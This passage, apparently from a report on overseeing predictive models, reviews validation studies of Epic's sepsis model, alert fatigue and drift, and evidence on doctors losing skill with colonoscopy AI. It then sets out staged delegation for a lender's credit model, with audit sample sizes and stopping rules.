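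Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Each system had replaced the old alert with the new one but kept the old model running silently, so the researchers could compare both on the same patients.

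The new model was better everywhere. It scored a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not 82% to 92% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the old model. But more than 100 organisations were still using the old model in August 2025.

Performance also varied between sites even after local adjustment. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set its alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare could set it at 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases. With alerts set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% of flagged patients at Michigan developed sepsis, compared with 26% at the best site. The evaluation also excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because they began within the first hour, before a blood count was available and the model could give a reliable score.

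These figures count each patient once, but a nurse has to deal with every alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that, in its hospital data, the new model's score for telling patients with and without sepsis apart was 86% over a whole stay but only 62% for individual predictions. There were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Staff who see so many false alarms may start to dismiss all alerts, which is called *alert fatigue*. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but this would not make the remaining ones more accurate.

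*Drift* is a change in a model's performance after release, for instance because the patients, the laboratory equipment or the staff's habits have changed. It can be hard to recognise in sepsis models because evaluators usually identify cases from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If an alert prompts more of these orders, more patients will count as having sepsis and the model will seem to perform better. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found no change in sepsis rates after the switch. Their data began at launch and covered only two months at one system, so they provide little evidence of how the model's performance changes over time.

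A hospital can watch for drift by plotting four figures every month for each ward: the number of alerts, the share followed by confirmed sepsis, the share that staff dismissed and the share of scores with a missing input. A sudden rise in missing inputs can reveal a broken laboratory connection long before the hospital has enough outcomes to measure calibration.

### Whether users lose their own skill

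Even a model that stays accurate may leave its users less able to work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish colonoscopy centres that introduced software to mark possible polyps on the screen (reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*). The researchers looked only at colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without the software. The doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

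The study compared two periods, so something else may have changed between them. Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been rushed or tired. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, so that difference cannot explain the fall.

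The detection rate with the software switched on is also puzzling. The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists* gives it as 25.3%, which is below the rate before the software arrived, although trials have usually found that such software raises detection. A lower rate both with the software on and with it off suggests that workload or a change in patients played some part. Budzyń and colleagues described the study as generating a hypothesis rather than settling the question when they replied to letters about it, including one from van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

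A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with polyp-detection software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| | Before | With the software | After its removal |
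|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. But the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about five points, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors also had about a year and a half more experience by the end, which could have hidden some loss. The Norwegians had stopped using the software by then, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary.

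The evidence is too thin to show whether AI erodes skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, the review of clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of lost skill, the Polish one. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes lost skill from two other risks: trainees may never acquire a skill because the software does the work for them, and users at any stage of their careers may learn the software's mistakes, as did the physicians who came to believe in meaningless labels.

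Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling periods when the AI is switched off. A hospital would need about 820 colonoscopies in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so it has to pool results across doctors. A lender whose officers record a first judgment before seeing the score already has a continuous measure of their unaided skill. No one has tested whether making those judgments also preserves the skill.

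### Widening delegation in stages

An institution that wants the model to make more decisions can start with those where a mistake would do the least harm and add others only when the records support it. A lender could proceed as follows.

1. Run the model silently. It scores every application, but no officer sees the scores, so they cannot influence decisions. The lender checks calibration and looks for missing inputs.
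2. Show the scores as advice. Officers still decide every application, and the log shows whether they decide better with the scores than they did before.
3. Automate one narrow band. The software approves applications with a default risk below 1% and complete, consistent inputs. Auditors re-examine a random sample without seeing what the software decided.
4. Raise the limit to 2% and later to 3%, with a fresh audit at each step. A clean record below 1% says little about applications between 1% and 2%.

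The lender has to define what counts as an error before it starts. A default is not necessarily an error, since about one in 100 loans with a 1% risk will default even if the model is perfect. Auditors can immediately check for process mistakes, such as using another person's credit file or entering an income with an extra zero. The lender compares the default rate with the predicted rate once the loans have matured.

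Suppose auditors check 300 randomly chosen approvals and find no errors. If the true error rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$(1-p)^{300}.$$

If the software's error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 reviewed cases would be 4.9%. A lender that finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than about 1%. In general, finding no errors in $n$ reviewed cases rules out rates above roughly $3/n$ at the same confidence level. If the software approves 20,000 loans a year, a 1% rate still means 200 errors. At $30 each, the 300 reviews cost $9,000. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the lender would need about 3,000 reviews with no errors, at a cost of $90,000.

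The same calculation applies to the Utah pilot, where doctors review 250 renewals in each class of medication. Even if all 250 had been right, the error rate could be as high as 1.2%. That may be tolerable for a skin cream but not for a blood thinner, so the number of reviews should depend on the harm an error could do.

A clean audit is weaker evidence if the auditors miss errors. If they recognise only half, finding none in 300 cases is compatible with a true error rate of 2%. The lender can test the auditors by mixing in a few files with known mistakes. It also must not keep auditing until it gets a clean batch. With a true error rate of 1%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of 12 monthly batches will be clean, so the decision to expand must take every batch into account.

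Organizations should set stopping rules before automation begins, because managers will find it harder to stop once they have reassigned the staff. Suppose the lender can tolerate a 1% error rate and audits 300 approvals a month. At that rate it expects about three errors, so it could return the whole band to officers if it finds seven or more. A system with a 1% error rate would trigger this rule by chance about one month in 30. If the error rate tripled, each monthly audit would have about an 80% chance of triggering the rule.

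Some events should trigger an immediate stop to automation, without waiting for an audit, such as a single error that seriously harms someone, a jump in missing inputs, or defaults well above the predicted rate in any group of borrowers. The person who can stop the system should not be paid according to how many loans it approves. A new version of the model should go back to silent running, because only the old version has been audited.
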